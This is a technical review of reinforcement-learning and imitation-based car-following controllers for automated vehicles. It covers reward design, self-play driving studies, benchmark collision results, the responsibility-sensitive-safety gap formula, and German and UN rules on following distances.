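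The jerk values cast doubt on the word "human-like". Liu and He give no unit, but if these are average magnitudes in m/s³, the GRPO policy changes its acceleration by 1.6 m/s² every tenth of a second on NGSIM. This barely affects the reward, because an acceleration that flips between −0.8 and +0.8 m/s² at every step makes the speed rise and fall by only 0.08 m/s, less than 1% at 10 m/s. The car can therefore keep nearly the right position and speed while constantly shaking its passengers. Liu and He recommend adding jerk and time to collision to the reward.

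The finding that drivers in the two countries have different following styles is less well supported. The California recordings from 2005 show mostly cars and the Chinese recordings from 2024 show trucks, so vehicle type could explain much of the difference.

### Short gaps and weak braking

Rewarding a policy for resembling a driver reduces the drift that makes policies trained by supervised learning crash, but a policy that perfectly copies a driver who follows 0.5 s behind the car ahead still gets the highest possible reward. Like the RMSPE, the gap reward doesn't distinguish between gaps that are too short and gaps that are too long, and the replays still contain few emergencies.

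Human data can make a learned controller follow more closely. *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience* (2021) compared two DDPG policies, one of which had first learned from human driving. That policy reacted sooner to a leader with a specially designed speed profile and kept much closer to it at constant speed. The researchers count this as more efficient driving. The quicker reaction is a safety benefit, but it has to offset the added risk of the shorter gap.

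The policy's 3 m/s² braking limit also reflects human habits, because it comes from the recordings, although the drivers could have braked harder. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the leader brakes at 6 m/s². The leader stops in 52 m, while the policy needs 104 m even if it brakes fully from the first instant, so it needs a gap of at least 52 m, or 2.1 s. The aggressive Shanghai drivers kept an average time gap of 1.73 s, which is 43 m at that speed, so a policy that copied them faithfully would hit the leader.

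Zhu and colleagues state that their method doesn't address safety or human errors in the data. They leave safety to a separate collision-avoidance system and the errors to software that would filter unusual driving out of the recordings. Their next controller, in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is rewarded for safety, efficiency and comfort instead of resemblance to a human driver.

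## Reinforcement learning for safety, efficiency and comfort

A reward for matching recorded driving is highest when the policy copies the driver exactly, even if that driver tailgates. An engineer can instead score the driving itself by writing a formula for good car-following and training the policy to find the accelerations that earn the highest total score.

In *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (preprint 2019, journal 2020), Zhu and colleagues gave three reasons for moving away from imitating human drivers. People may not drive in the best way, owners may not want a car that drives as they do, and safety, efficiency and comfort deserve to be goals in their own right. The same three goals recur in the roughly 100 studies that Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) surveyed in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous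 Driving*. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) uses terms from the 2019 paper, scoring a highway controller on TTC and jerk, and adds a penalty of 50 for any collision.

### The three terms of the reward

Zhu and colleagues took 1,341 stretches of car following from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80, which cover 45 minutes of building and full congestion on one afternoon in April 2005. They trained on 938 stretches and tested on the rest. They kept the state, the DDPG algorithm, the small networks and the 3 m/s² limit on acceleration and braking from the earlier imitation study, but raised the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 per step. A reward five seconds ahead therefore counts for 61% of an immediate one instead of 0.5%. A policy needs this longer horizon to learn about gaps because they change slowly.

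The reward at each step is

reward = TTC term + headway term − jerk term

TTC term = ln(TTC / 7) if TTC is between 0 and 7 s, otherwise 0

headway term = exp(−(ln h − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (hσ√(2π)), with μ = 0.4226 and σ = 0.4365

jerk term = jerk² / 3600

where h is the time headway in seconds. All three terms have a weight of 1.

The 7 s threshold is the 10th percentile of the TTC values in the recordings. The penalty is 0.34 at a TTC of 5 s and 1.95 at 1 s, and it grows without limit as TTC approaches zero. The headway term is a lognormal curve that the researchers fitted to the drivers' headways, so it is highest at the headways that drivers kept most often. Dividing by 3600 keeps the jerk term between 0 and 1, because the acceleration limits allow a jerk of at most 60 m/s³.

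Suppose the follower drives at 10 m/s, 7 m behind a leader 5 m long, and is closing at 2 m/s. The TTC is 3.5 s, which adds −0.69 to the reward. The headway is (7 + 5) / 10 = 1.2 s, which adds 0.65. A jerk of −3 m/s³ subtracts 0.0025, so the total reward is about −0.04. If the two speeds were equal and the acceleration constant, the reward at the same gap would be 0.65.

### The reward at equal speeds

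When both cars hold the same speed, the TTC and jerk terms are zero and only the headway term is left.

| Time headway | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.07 |
| 0.8 s | 0.38 |
| 1.0 s | 0.57 |
| 1.26 s | 0.66 |
| 1.5 s | 0.61 |
| 2.0 s | 0.38 |
| 3.0 s | 0.09 |

The steady headway with the highest reward is therefore the one most common on Interstate 80 in 2005. The policy no longer copies any single driver, but its steady gap is still based on how people drive. The reward for a 1 s headway is 50% higher than for the 2 s that US driver training programmes recommend, and even 0.8 s has a slightly higher reward than 2 s.

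A policy that settles at the peak of the lognormal curve, 1.26 s, also follows more closely than those drivers usually did. The curve has a median of 1.53 s and a mean of 1.68 s, and by its estimate drivers kept a headway of more than 1.26 s about two-thirds of the time.

The actual gap is also shorter than these headway figures, because Zhu and colleagues include the leader's length in the headway. At 10 m/s behind a 5 m car, a headway of 1.26 s leaves a gap of 7.6 m, or 0.76 s.

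### Results behind recorded leaders

The policy's minimum TTC fell below 5 s in about 8% of stretches, compared with nearly 35% for the human drivers. Its headways stayed between 1 and 2 s, while the drivers' ranged from almost 0 to 6 s. Its jerk stayed within ±5 m/s³, half the drivers' range. The average reward levelled off at about 0.64, so the policy must have spent most of its time near the best headway and rarely closed in fast.

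TTC improved because the policy learned to reduce its closing speed by matching the leader's speed early, instead of approaching fast and then braking. The policy also stopped using headways below 1 s, a separate gain that TTC does not measure. But it also gave up the long headways that leave the most room for an emergency stop.

The training reward includes all three test measures, so good scores are stronger evidence that training worked than that the driving is safe by any other standard. The braking test that Laughter applied to the Nanjing recordings would be more independent of the reward, because it penalises short gaps at equal speeds. The researchers also trained for 60 rounds and kept the version with the highest reward on the test stretches. The jerk comparison favours the policy, because the drivers' jerk is calculated from positions recorded by camera, which contain measurement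 errors, while the simulated car's jerk has no such errors.

The leaders replayed recorded driving, so the policy encountered only the braking that happened in that traffic jam. Its braking limit would matter if a leader braked harder. In the earlier example of a leader braking at 6 m/s² from 25 m/s, a policy with the same braking limit as this one needed a gap of 52 m, but a headway of 1.26 s leaves at most 31.5 m.

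### Weights and targets

Behind a leader at constant speed, changing the reward weights does not change the best gap. Only the headway term is active, and multiplying it by 10 leaves its peak at 1.26 s. An engineer who wants a longer steady gap has to change the headway reward curve.

The weights matter when speeds change. Suppose the follower can either brake abruptly now, with a jerk of 20 m/s³ for one step, or brake smoothly and spend a second at a TTC of 5 s. With equal weights, the penalty is 0.11 for abrupt braking and about 3.4 for smooth braking, so the policy learns to brake abruptly. Smooth braking has the lower penalty only if the weight on jerk is above 30. A larger TTC weight can also lengthen the gap behind a leader whose speed keeps varying, because a longer gap prevents some moments of low TTC.

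*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets passengers choose between driving modes. In comfort mode, the car-following reward is twice a TTC score plus 1.5 times a headway score minus the square of the jerk. If jerk is in m/s³, a jerk of 2 lowers the reward by 4 per step, compared with about 0.001 in the 2019 reward, which divides the squared jerk by 3600. Comfort mode also reduces the reward for speed.

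Other designers specify the desired gap directly in the reward. *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* (2025) penalises departures from a time gap of 1 s plus a minimum distance (weight 7.5) and from a speed of 10 m/s (weight 5). A further term falls to −50 as a collision nears. During training, random cars brake hard for up to 3 s, and the distance readings contain random errors of typically half a metre. Training therefore includes emergencies that are rare in recorded traffic, although the target gap is still short.

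### Separate policies for free driving and following

In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021) object that earlier designs, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, allow too narrow a range of accelerations for full braking, use a reward that does not cover driving on an empty road, and are tested on data similar to the training data.

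They trained two policies with DDPG. One earns more as the car approaches its desired speed and nothing above it. The other handles following. Both output an acceleration and the car applies the lower one, so if the first gives 1 m/s² and the second −2 m/s², the car brakes at 2 m/s². Braking can reach 9 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road. The reward for following is

reward = safety term + 0.5 × gap term − 0.004 × (jerk / 2)²

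Hart and colleagues give jerk a weight of 0.004, compared with 1 in the 2019 reward, but penalize the same jerk 3.6 times as much. They divide jerk by 2 m/s³ before squaring it, whereas Zhu and colleagues in effect divide by 60. Weights from two papers are comparable only after allowing for such scaling.

The safety term replaces TTC with the braking needed to avoid a collision if the leader keeps its speed, and it penalises required braking above a comfortable 2 m/s². This distinguishes between situations with the same TTC. Closing at 10 m/s from 50 m and at 1 m/s from 5 m both give a TTC of 5 s, but the first requires braking at 1 m/s² and the second at only 0.1 m/s². The printed formula, closing speed squared divided by the gap, gives twice the correct figure, so the penalty starts earlier.

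The gap term in the reward peaks at 2 m plus 1.5 s of travel, or 24.5 m at 15 m/s. The designers chose this target and can change it. Policies trained to target time gaps of 1, 1.5 and 2 s kept roughly those gaps behind a lead vehicle recorded in Naples. Although the reward weights were the same, the policy with the shortest gap accelerated and braked hardest because it had less room to smooth out the lead vehicle's changes of speed.

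Hart and colleagues trained a car-following policy behind artificial leaders whose speed varied at random between 0 and 60 km/h. When a test leader braked at 9 m/s² to a standstill, the follower stopped behind it without braking harder than about 5 m/s². Behind 15 recorded leaders, the policy's TTC was mostly higher than that of an IDM with the same settings, but its lowest TTC was slightly lower, at 1.99 s against 2.04 s.

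They fitted the IDM to a Naples driver and put the five fitted values, including a time gap of 0.83 s, into the reward. They then trained the policy behind artificial leaders, without the driver's trajectory. The policy still matched the driver's gaps slightly better than the fitted IDM did, with an error of 389 against 418. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that a policy can imitate much of a person's following style, including a short gap, from a few numbers in its reward.

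### A reward that also counts the car behind

Braking late and hard can keep a car from hitting the one ahead but expose it to a collision from behind. In *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following*, Shi, Ai and colleagues (2022) therefore gave the policy the gap to the car behind and that car's relative speed. They kept the 2019 reward, with a TTC threshold of 4 s, and added the same TTC and headway terms for the car behind.

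The policies were trained on a simulated loop road with ten cars, five of which were learning. The "human" cars followed the IDM, a car-following formula, so "better than human" in the title means better than that formula. In a second test, a line of cars followed a leader whose speed oscillated. The table compares one-sided and two-sided policies that had the same type of centralised training.

| Policy | Headway target | Average headway | Safety score |
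|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1.26 s | 1.34 s | 0.59 |
| Two-sided | 1.26 s | 1.37 s | 0.67 |
| One-sided | 0.8 s | 0.99 s | −1.66 |
| Two-sided | 0.8 s | 1.01 s | 0.49 |

A higher score means a longer TTC. The stated formula cannot produce a positive score, so the published scores must come from some variant of it, and only their order is informative. Shortening the headway target from 1.26 to 0.8 s, with every weight unchanged, made the one-sided policy much less safe. The IDM's score also fell sharply when its headway was shortened, so the cause is the shorter gap rather than the learning.

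At the shorter target, the two-sided policy scored far better at almost the same average headway, but its jerk was higher in both tests. A version in which each car learned from its own observations did better still, with an average headway of 0.83 s and a score of 0.58. Shi and colleagues give one figure per policy and don't report the spread across training runs, which matters because DDPG runs with identical settings can produce very different results.

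The rear terms could also backfire with a tailgater. Suppose the policy's car has a headway of 1.26 s and the car behind it has one of 0.54 s. At equal speeds, the two headway terms add up to 0.76. If the policy's car moves forward until both headways are 0.9 s, they add up to 0.98. The policy therefore gets a higher reward for giving up more than a quarter of its own headway, and the tailgater can then close up again.

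### Recorded experience in a second stage

A policy trained with a reward function can also learn from recorded driving without simply copying it. In *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience*, Li and Okhrin first trained a policy in a simulator using the reward function of Hart and colleagues. They then filled a second replay buffer with 24 minutes of driving recorded in Naples, calculated the reward for each human action, and continued training on data from both buffers. Drivers' poor decisions receive low rewards, so the policy can learn to avoid them.

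Li and Okhrin tried every share of human data from 10% to 100% in steps of ten and judged 60% the best. With 100%, the policy became worse than before the second stage, staying too far behind the car ahead and changing speed needlessly. A policy trained only on the recordings from the start failed, as did a network that copied the drivers. The likely reason is that the critic has to estimate the value of accelerations that no driver chose. In a simulator, the policy can try these accelerations and the critic can correct its estimates, but fixed recordings don't allow this.

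In a 150 s replay from Naples, the mixed policy's lowest TTC was 3.37 s, compared with 0.48 s before the second stage, 1.73 s for the real driver and 1.98 s for the IDM. The researchers had used that replay to choose the 60% share, so their five NGSIM replays are a fairer test. In those five, the mixed policy's TTC never fell below 3.5 s, while the real drivers' lowest values ranged from 0.75 to 2.86 s. The policy without human data did better than the mixed one in one of the five. Six replays are too few to establish how often either policy's TTC would become dangerously low.

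### Driving learned without human recordings

In early 2025, a team at Apple went further and trained a driving policy without any human driving data (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*). They used self-play, in which copies of one policy drive among each other and improve together. Up to 150 simulated road users shared each map, and training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days. The policy was rewarded for reaching destinations and staying centred in the lane, and penalised for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration, among other things.

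Each simulated driver received its own random weights for these terms. The policy takes as input the weights of the driver it controls, but not those of other drivers, so a single network learned styles from cautious to reckless. An engineer can select a style by setting the input weights, without retraining.

The policy trained by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, including scenes taken from recorded traffic. When every simulated driver was set to be cautious, each drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents. The researchers call the driving naturalistic because the policy scored 0.62 on a benchmark that compares simulated with recorded behaviour, higher than several models trained on human data. However, no passengers or other drivers judged it, and comparisons of distributions can be misleading. On highD, for example,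 random drivers outscored the IDM.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, had less success with a system similar to Gigaflow, Apple's simulator and policy. They trained networks a tenth of the size on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and their best policy scored 30 out of 100 on one benchmark, against Gigaflow's 93. Some policies avoided the penalty for a red light by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. In about 14% of the failures the team examined on recorded scenes, the policy hit a vehicle ahead or to the side that had braked.

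In their records, cars with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of pairs would include such a car if cars were paired at random. However, weights above 0.25 made no further difference to how often cars hit the edge of the road.

Self-play may not be essential. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained alone among recorded and IDM-controlled cars did about as well as one trained by self-play. Road users also don't all need the same kind of reward. Apple's policy already controlled cyclists and pedestrians as well as vehicles, and *SHRED* (2026) trains all three together with a separate reward design for each.

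### A small amount of human data

There are many ways to drive without colliding, and some of them would surprise people. Both *SPACeR* (2025) and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describe keeping self-play close to human behaviour as a main difficulty. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data this requires.

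The reward consisted only of 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The researchers first trained a small network to copy human drivers and then froze it. During self-play, they penalised the policy for the KL divergence between the frozen network's action distribution and its own. The penalty applies in the states that the policy reaches, which avoids the main fault of supervised copying. They tested the policies among replayed human road users in 10,000 scenes of about nine seconds each and compared them with SMART, an imitation model.

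| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, though the policy left the road more often. Thirty hours of data did not reduce at-fault collisions any further. Self-play alone produced rushed driving, with scenes lasting 38 steps on average instead of 64, because discounting makes the reward for arriving early larger. The human data also raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725. The imitation policy had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often, so the most human-like policy by that measure was again not the safest.

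These results imply a smaller role for imitation. A policy learns to avoid collisions better from a reward and extensive simulated practice than by copying human drivers. Human recordings are still useful for behavior the reward does not specify, such as pace and when to give way, and a small amount may be enough. An engineer can also supply those conventions through extra reward terms, as the Apple team did, so training without recordings still relies on human knowledge of how to drive.

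Human data can lengthen or shorten the gap in car following, depending on whether the reward alone produces a shorter or longer gap than human drivers keep. Cornelisse and colleagues observed longer following distances after adding human data, because the policy trained on the reward alone had driven hurriedly. Li and Okhrin's policy moved closer to the leader, because its reward targeted a time gap of 1.5 s and drivers in Naples followed more closely than that.

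## Where human gaps conflict with safe margins

A learned controller can crash because it copies drivers badly, or because it accurately copies gaps that are too short for an emergency stop. Replay tests mostly expose bad copying. To check whether an accurate copy is safe, an engineer has to calculate what would happen in an emergency stop, and the result depends on the assumed braking performance and reaction times.

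### Gap errors and collisions in FollowNet

In the FollowNet benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested five models on the same recordings. Two were formulas: the IDM and the Gazis–Herman–Rothery (GHR) model, an early rule that reacts mainly to relative speed. Two were supervised networks, one plain and one LSTM, and the fifth was a DDPG policy. They used 70% of the events in each collection for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. Each formula used one set of parameter values for the average driver, which a search program chose to minimise the gap error.

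The table gives the mean square error of the gap, in m², and any collisions. DAS1 and DAS2 are two parts of the SPMD data.

| Test data | IDM | Plain network | LSTM | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 27.5 | 24.1, 75 collisions | 22.9, 7 collisions | 38.5 |
| SPMD, DAS1 | 369.0 | 56.0, 291 collisions | 70.7, 274 collisions | 199.4 |
| SPMD, DAS2 | 138.7 | 24.1, 87 collisions | 22.5, 56 collisions | 89.3 |
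| Waymo | 39.2 | 16.8, 10 collisions | 13.8, 1 collision | 33.9 |
| NGSIM | 55.0 | 29.0, 1 collision | 23.9, 5 collisions | 46.9 |
| Lyft | 104.3 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 87.0 |

The contrast is sharpest on DAS1, where the plain network's error was less than a sixth of the IDM's, but the network hit the lead vehicle in 291 of about 2,499 test events, or 11.6%. In their preprint, Chen and colleagues label the collision rates as percentages, although the rates are per thousand. They correct the label in the journal version.

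The human drivers had followed the same leaders without a collision, so these crashes are failures of imitation. The plain network's root-mean-square gap error on DAS1 was 7.5 m, and drivers in the SPMD data kept an average gap of around 25 m. An error of that size in the wrong direction would use up about 30% of the average gap. The IDM was typically 19 m off but never crashed, because its braking rises steeply as the gap closes. The networks had been trained on the error in the gap itself, so this training alone does not prevent collisions.

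Accuracy and safety do not always conflict this much. On highD, the GHR formula caused no collisions, and its error of 23.8 m² was slightly lower than the plain network's and close to the LSTM's. On Lyft, where drivers left the longest gaps, neither network caused a collision.

In a separate test that replayed highD events lasting 30 s instead of 15 s, the LSTM's collision rate rose from 0.4% to 7.1% and the plain network's rose from 4.0% to 8.6%. The formulas and the DDPG policy again had no collisions. The longer test had only about 200 events, so its rates are imprecise, but the increase is consistent with errors building up during a replay.

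The benchmark's TTC figures could be misleading on their own. On DAS1, the "minimum TTC" is 33.8 s for the plain network and 29.7 s for the IDM, so the plain network appears safer despite its 291 crashes. TTC falls to zero in a crash, so these figures cannot be the lowest values in the test. They are probably averages of each event's minimum, which a few very large values can dominate.

### Why the DDPG policy did not crash

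The DDPG policy had a larger gap error than both networks on every collection, and a smaller one than the IDM on all except highD. Its reward explains much of this. In the journal version it is

reward = max(−log(relative gap error), 1) + collision penalty

where the penalty is a negative number that applies only in a crash. If the logarithm is natural, a 10% gap error earns 2.3 and a 37% error earns 1. Any larger error also earns 1, so a policy that is 50% too far back has nothing to gain from moving slightly closer to the driver's gap. A collision ends the event, so a policy that crashes with 50 steps left also loses at least 50 points of future reward, before discounting.

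In the preprint's formula, the minus sign comes before the maximum. The reward would then be −1 for every gap error up to 272%, so it would hardly depend on how closely the policy matched the driver. A policy trained on that reward would probably not have matched drivers better than the IDM on five of the six collections, so the results fit the journal formula better.

The policy therefore avoided crashes at least partly because its designers stopped rewarding pure imitation. It also drove very roughly, and neither part of the reward penalises jerk. Its average jerk was 33.4 on highD, compared with 0.09 for the IDM and 0.04 for the LSTM. Chen and colleagues give no unit, but if the figures are in m/s³, the policy's acceleration changed by more than 3 m/s² every tenth of a second on average.

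### The safe distance in responsibility-sensitive safety

These tests don't show whether the recorded drivers' gaps were long enough, and finding out through longer test drives would be slow. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours. To show statistically that an automated car is a thousand times safer, engineers would need about a billion hours of driving, and they would have to start again after every software change. By comparison, the events in FollowNet total at least 337 hours.

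The three researchers, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of formal rules instead, called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). Its rule for following gives the shortest gap from which a car can still stop behind its leader under stated worst-case assumptions:

safe gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the follower's speed, u the leader's speed and ρ the follower's response time. During the response time, the follower may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

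The follower's guaranteed braking is assumed to be weaker than the leader's hardest braking, so once the two speeds are equal, the leader slows faster and the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and the proof only has to show that the cars do not overlap at those two moments.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower holds its speed for 1 s before responding, then brakes at 6 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 30 m before braking and 900 / 12 = 75 m while braking. The leader stops in 900 / 16 = 56.25 m. The safe gap is therefore 30 + 75 − 56.25 = 48.75 m, a time gap of 1.63 s.

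At 30 m/s, a time gap of 1.3 s is a distance of 39 m. The leader travels another 56.25 m while braking, so it stops 95.25 m ahead of where the follower was when the braking began. The follower covers 30 m during its response time, which leaves 65.25 m. Braking at 6 m/s² over that distance slows it from 30 m/s to √(900 − 2 × 6 × 65.25) = 10.8 m/s, so it hits the stationary leader at 39 km/h.

If both cars brake at 6 m/s², their braking distances cancel and a gap of 30 m is enough. A driver following at 1.3 s then stops with 9 m to spare. Whether that following gap is judged safe or dangerous therefore depends on the braking assumption.

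### How much the assumptions matter

The table applies the formula to two cars at 30 m/s. Acceleration and braking are in m/s².

| Response time | Acceleration during response | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Safe gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0 | 6 | 6 | 30 m | 1.0 s |
| 0.5 s | 0 | 6 | 8 | 34 m | 1.1 s |
| 1 s | 0 | 6 | 8 | 49 m | 1.6 s |
| 1 s | 2 | 6 | 8 | 60 m | 2.0 s |
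| 2 s | 0 | 6 | 8 | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| 1 s | 0 | 3 | 8 | 124 m | 4.1 s |

The last row uses the braking limit that Zhu and colleagues gave their policies. At that limit, the required gap is two and a half times the gap needed with braking at 6 m/s².

The row with a 2 s response is relevant to cars already on sale, since cars under adaptive cruise control took 1.7 to 2.5 s to respond in the Swedish track tests. If a controller with that delay copies the gap of a driver who reacts in 1 s, it takes on more risk than the driver did. An automated system could justify a shorter gap than a person's only if its own response time were short enough.

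When both cars travel at the same speed v and the follower does not accelerate, the formula reduces to

safe time gap = ρ + (v / 2) × (1 / b − 1 / B)

If the follower responds after 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s² while the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum time gap that avoids a collision is 1.2 s when both cars are initially travelling at 10 m/s, 1.4 s at 20 m/s and 1.6 s at 30 m/s. A constant time gap therefore leaves a smaller margin at higher speeds whenever the leader may brake harder than the follower.

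Shanghai's "aggressive" drivers kept an average gap of 1.73 s in traffic averaging about 10 m/s, which passes this test comfortably, although their shortest gaps may not. The time gap of about 1 s that is common in highD fails the test at a typical speed of 80 km/h. A driver whose time gap equals their response time travels the full length of the gap before starting to brake. If that driver brakes at 6 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s², the driver hits the leader at half the original speed, here 40 km/h. If both brake equally hard, the driver just stops in time.

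Reasonable people can make different assumptions about how hard the leader might brake. Hart and colleagues took 9 m/s² as roughly the limit on a dry road, so 8 m/s² is possible, but the hardest braking in the 827 minutes of data from Shanghai was 3.65 m/s². Human gaps are ample for ordinary driving, but many are too short if the leader brakes as hard as a modern car can.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming harder braking by the leader covers more emergencies but makes the car drive more defensively. If the assumed braking were unlimited, the car would have to treat every leader as already stationary. At 30 m/s, with the other values above, that would require a gap of 105 m, and traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ between automated and human-driven cars and between dry and icy roads.

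The rule also requires the follower to brake when the gap falls below the safe distance. It must start braking at b or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not start while the gap is unsafe. A follower that starts from a safe position and obeys the rule never hits the leader, provided the leader stays within the assumed braking limit and does not reverse. An engineer can build the rule into a safety filter, a separate check on a learned policy's output.

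### Recommended and legal gaps

Officially recommended following gaps are usually longer than the gaps people keep. Road authorities in Britain and much of the European Union recommend 2 s, and US advice ranges from 2 to 4 s depending on the source. German drivers learn the "half the speedometer" rule, under which the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. Since 1 m/s is 3.6 km/h, this gives a minimum time gap of 1.8 s at every speed.

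Like RSS, German law requires a gap long enough to stop behind a car that brakes suddenly, but it doesn't put numbers on that gap. The numbers are in the schedule of traffic fines, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr, Bau und Stadtentwicklung's *Bußgeldkatalog-Verordnung* (2013), as amended in August 2026. It sets a fine of €25 for following too closely at up to 80 km/h if nobody is endangered. Above 80 km/h, the fine is €35 as long as the gap in metres is at least a quarter of the speed in km/h, or 0.9 s. A separate, stricter scale applies to shorter gaps. For example, BGN's *Abstand*, a leaflet from a German workplace accident insurer, lists €240 and a one-month driving ban for driving at more than 130 km/h with a gap of less than three-tenths of half the speedometer reading, in metres, which is 0.54 s, or 21 m at 140 km/h.

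The next table puts these figures beside the others at 108 km/h.

| Rule or habit | Time gap | Gap at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| German rule of thumb | 1.8 s | 54 m |
| RSS with 1 s response and braking of 6 and 8 m/s² | 1.63 s | 49 m |
| Common time gap in highD | about 1 s | 30 m |
| Start of Germany's stricter scale of fines | 0.9 s | 27 m |
| Shortest ACC setting in the ISO standard | 0.8 s | 24 m |

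Drivers who keep the time gap common in highD are just above the threshold for the heavier fines, but their gap is little more than half the recommended one. A camera that checks only for those fines would not flag a learned controller that copied these drivers. The controller's gap would still be shorter than recommended and, under the assumed braking, shorter than the RSS distance.

A car set to the shortest time gap in ISO's standard for adaptive cruise control would fall under the stricter scale of fines for following too closely on a German motorway. The standard specifies which time gaps a system may offer, but the driver is responsible for choosing a lawful one. Engineers therefore cannot treat the standard's minimum as evidence that a gap is safe.

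The German schedule of fines has a simpler rule for heavy vehicles. The fine is €80 for driving a truck over 3.5 tonnes less than 50 m behind another vehicle at more than 50 km/h on a motorway. At 80 km/h, a 50 m gap is equivalent to 2.25 s, more than twice the time gap common in highD.

When the system drives in place of the person, keeping a gap becomes part of the vehicle's type-approval requirements. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on roads with a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. It came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty register (2020). The original text, in a copy from MarkLines, limited these systems to 60 km/h.

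The regulation's rule for following, as reproduced by Lexploria, has the same form as a constant-time-gap rule:

minimum gap = present speed × minimum time gap

A table lists the minimum time gap for each speed. The manufacturer can choose a longer gap, including one based on an emergency-stop calculation.

The time gaps are based on law, not only on physics. Meeting notes at GlobalAutoRegs record an expert from Korea saying that traffic rules governed them. Later in 2021, a UN group was preparing rules for higher speeds. *UN R157* (2021), by GRVA, the UN working party for automated vehicles, reported that the group's work covered following distances that comply with traffic rules and smooth driving that does not amplify disturbances along a line of cars.

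### Cut-ins and road capacity

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic. The usual complaints about long gaps are that other cars cut into them, that they waste road space, and that a car with unusual habits surprises the drivers behind it.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 km/h with the recommended 54 m gap ahead. If a 5 m long car moves into the middle of that gap at the same speed, it has 24.5 m, or about 0.8 s, both in front and behind. The automated car must then drop back 29.5 m to restore its 54 m gap, which adds about one second to its travel time. Twenty such cut-ins would delay its passengers by only about 20 s, or about 40 s if each car that cut in also dropped back to 54 m behind the car ahead.

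If the automated car had kept 30 m instead, the car cutting in would have had 12.5 m, or 0.4 s, on each side. Fewer drivers would cut in because doing so would be much more dangerous. A short gap therefore reduces total risk only if it deters enough drivers to outweigh the added danger of each cut-in.

BGN advises German drivers to restore the minimum distance within 3 s of a cut-in, braking promptly but gently. But returning to 54 m in that time would take constant braking of 6.6 m/s², close to an emergency stop. Returning to 27 m, where the stricter scale of fines ends, would take less than 0.6 m/s². Regulation 157 sets no time limit. It requires the system to restore its minimum gap at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary.

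The argument about road space is stronger. In a steady line of cars, the number passing a point each hour is

flow = 3600 / (time gap + car length / speed)

At 30 m/s with 5 m cars, a time gap of 1 s, which is common in highD, gives about 3,090 cars per lane per hour. The RSS gap of 1.63 s gives about 2,010, and the German rule of thumb about 1,830. Moving from the 1 s gap to the RSS gap would therefore cut the lane's theoretical capacity by about a third.

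This advantage is smaller in real traffic, because the formula assumes that nobody ever has to brake. Short gaps can also let disturbances grow into traffic waves, which waste the space that the gaps save. Capacity matters only when the road is nearly full. On an emptier road, a car following at 2 s delays nobody, because it travels at the same speed as its leader.

### Collisions from behind

A driver behind an automated car reacts to its speed and brake lights. At a steady speed, these are the same whether the car follows its own leader at 1 s or 2 s. When the leader brakes, a longer gap in front of the automated car helps the driver behind it.

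Suppose three cars travel at 30 m/s and the first brakes at 8 m/s². The second is automated and responds in 1 s. With the RSS gap of 48.75 m, it has to brake at 6 m/s² to stop in time. With a gap of 90 m, braking at 3.9 m/s² is enough. The third car follows 30 m behind the automated one, and its driver also responds in 1 s and can brake at 6 m/s². The third car stops with no gap left in the first case and comes no closer than about 24 m in the second.

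Hard braking with no visible cause does surprise drivers. German law treats this as the leading driver's fault too. The schedule of fines from the Bundesministerium für Verkehr, Bau und Stadtentwicklung sets €20 for braking hard without a compelling reason if it endangers someone and €30 if it causes damage. A learned policy that brakes erratically, such as the DDPG policy in FollowNet, would endanger the car behind even if it kept a generous gap ahead.

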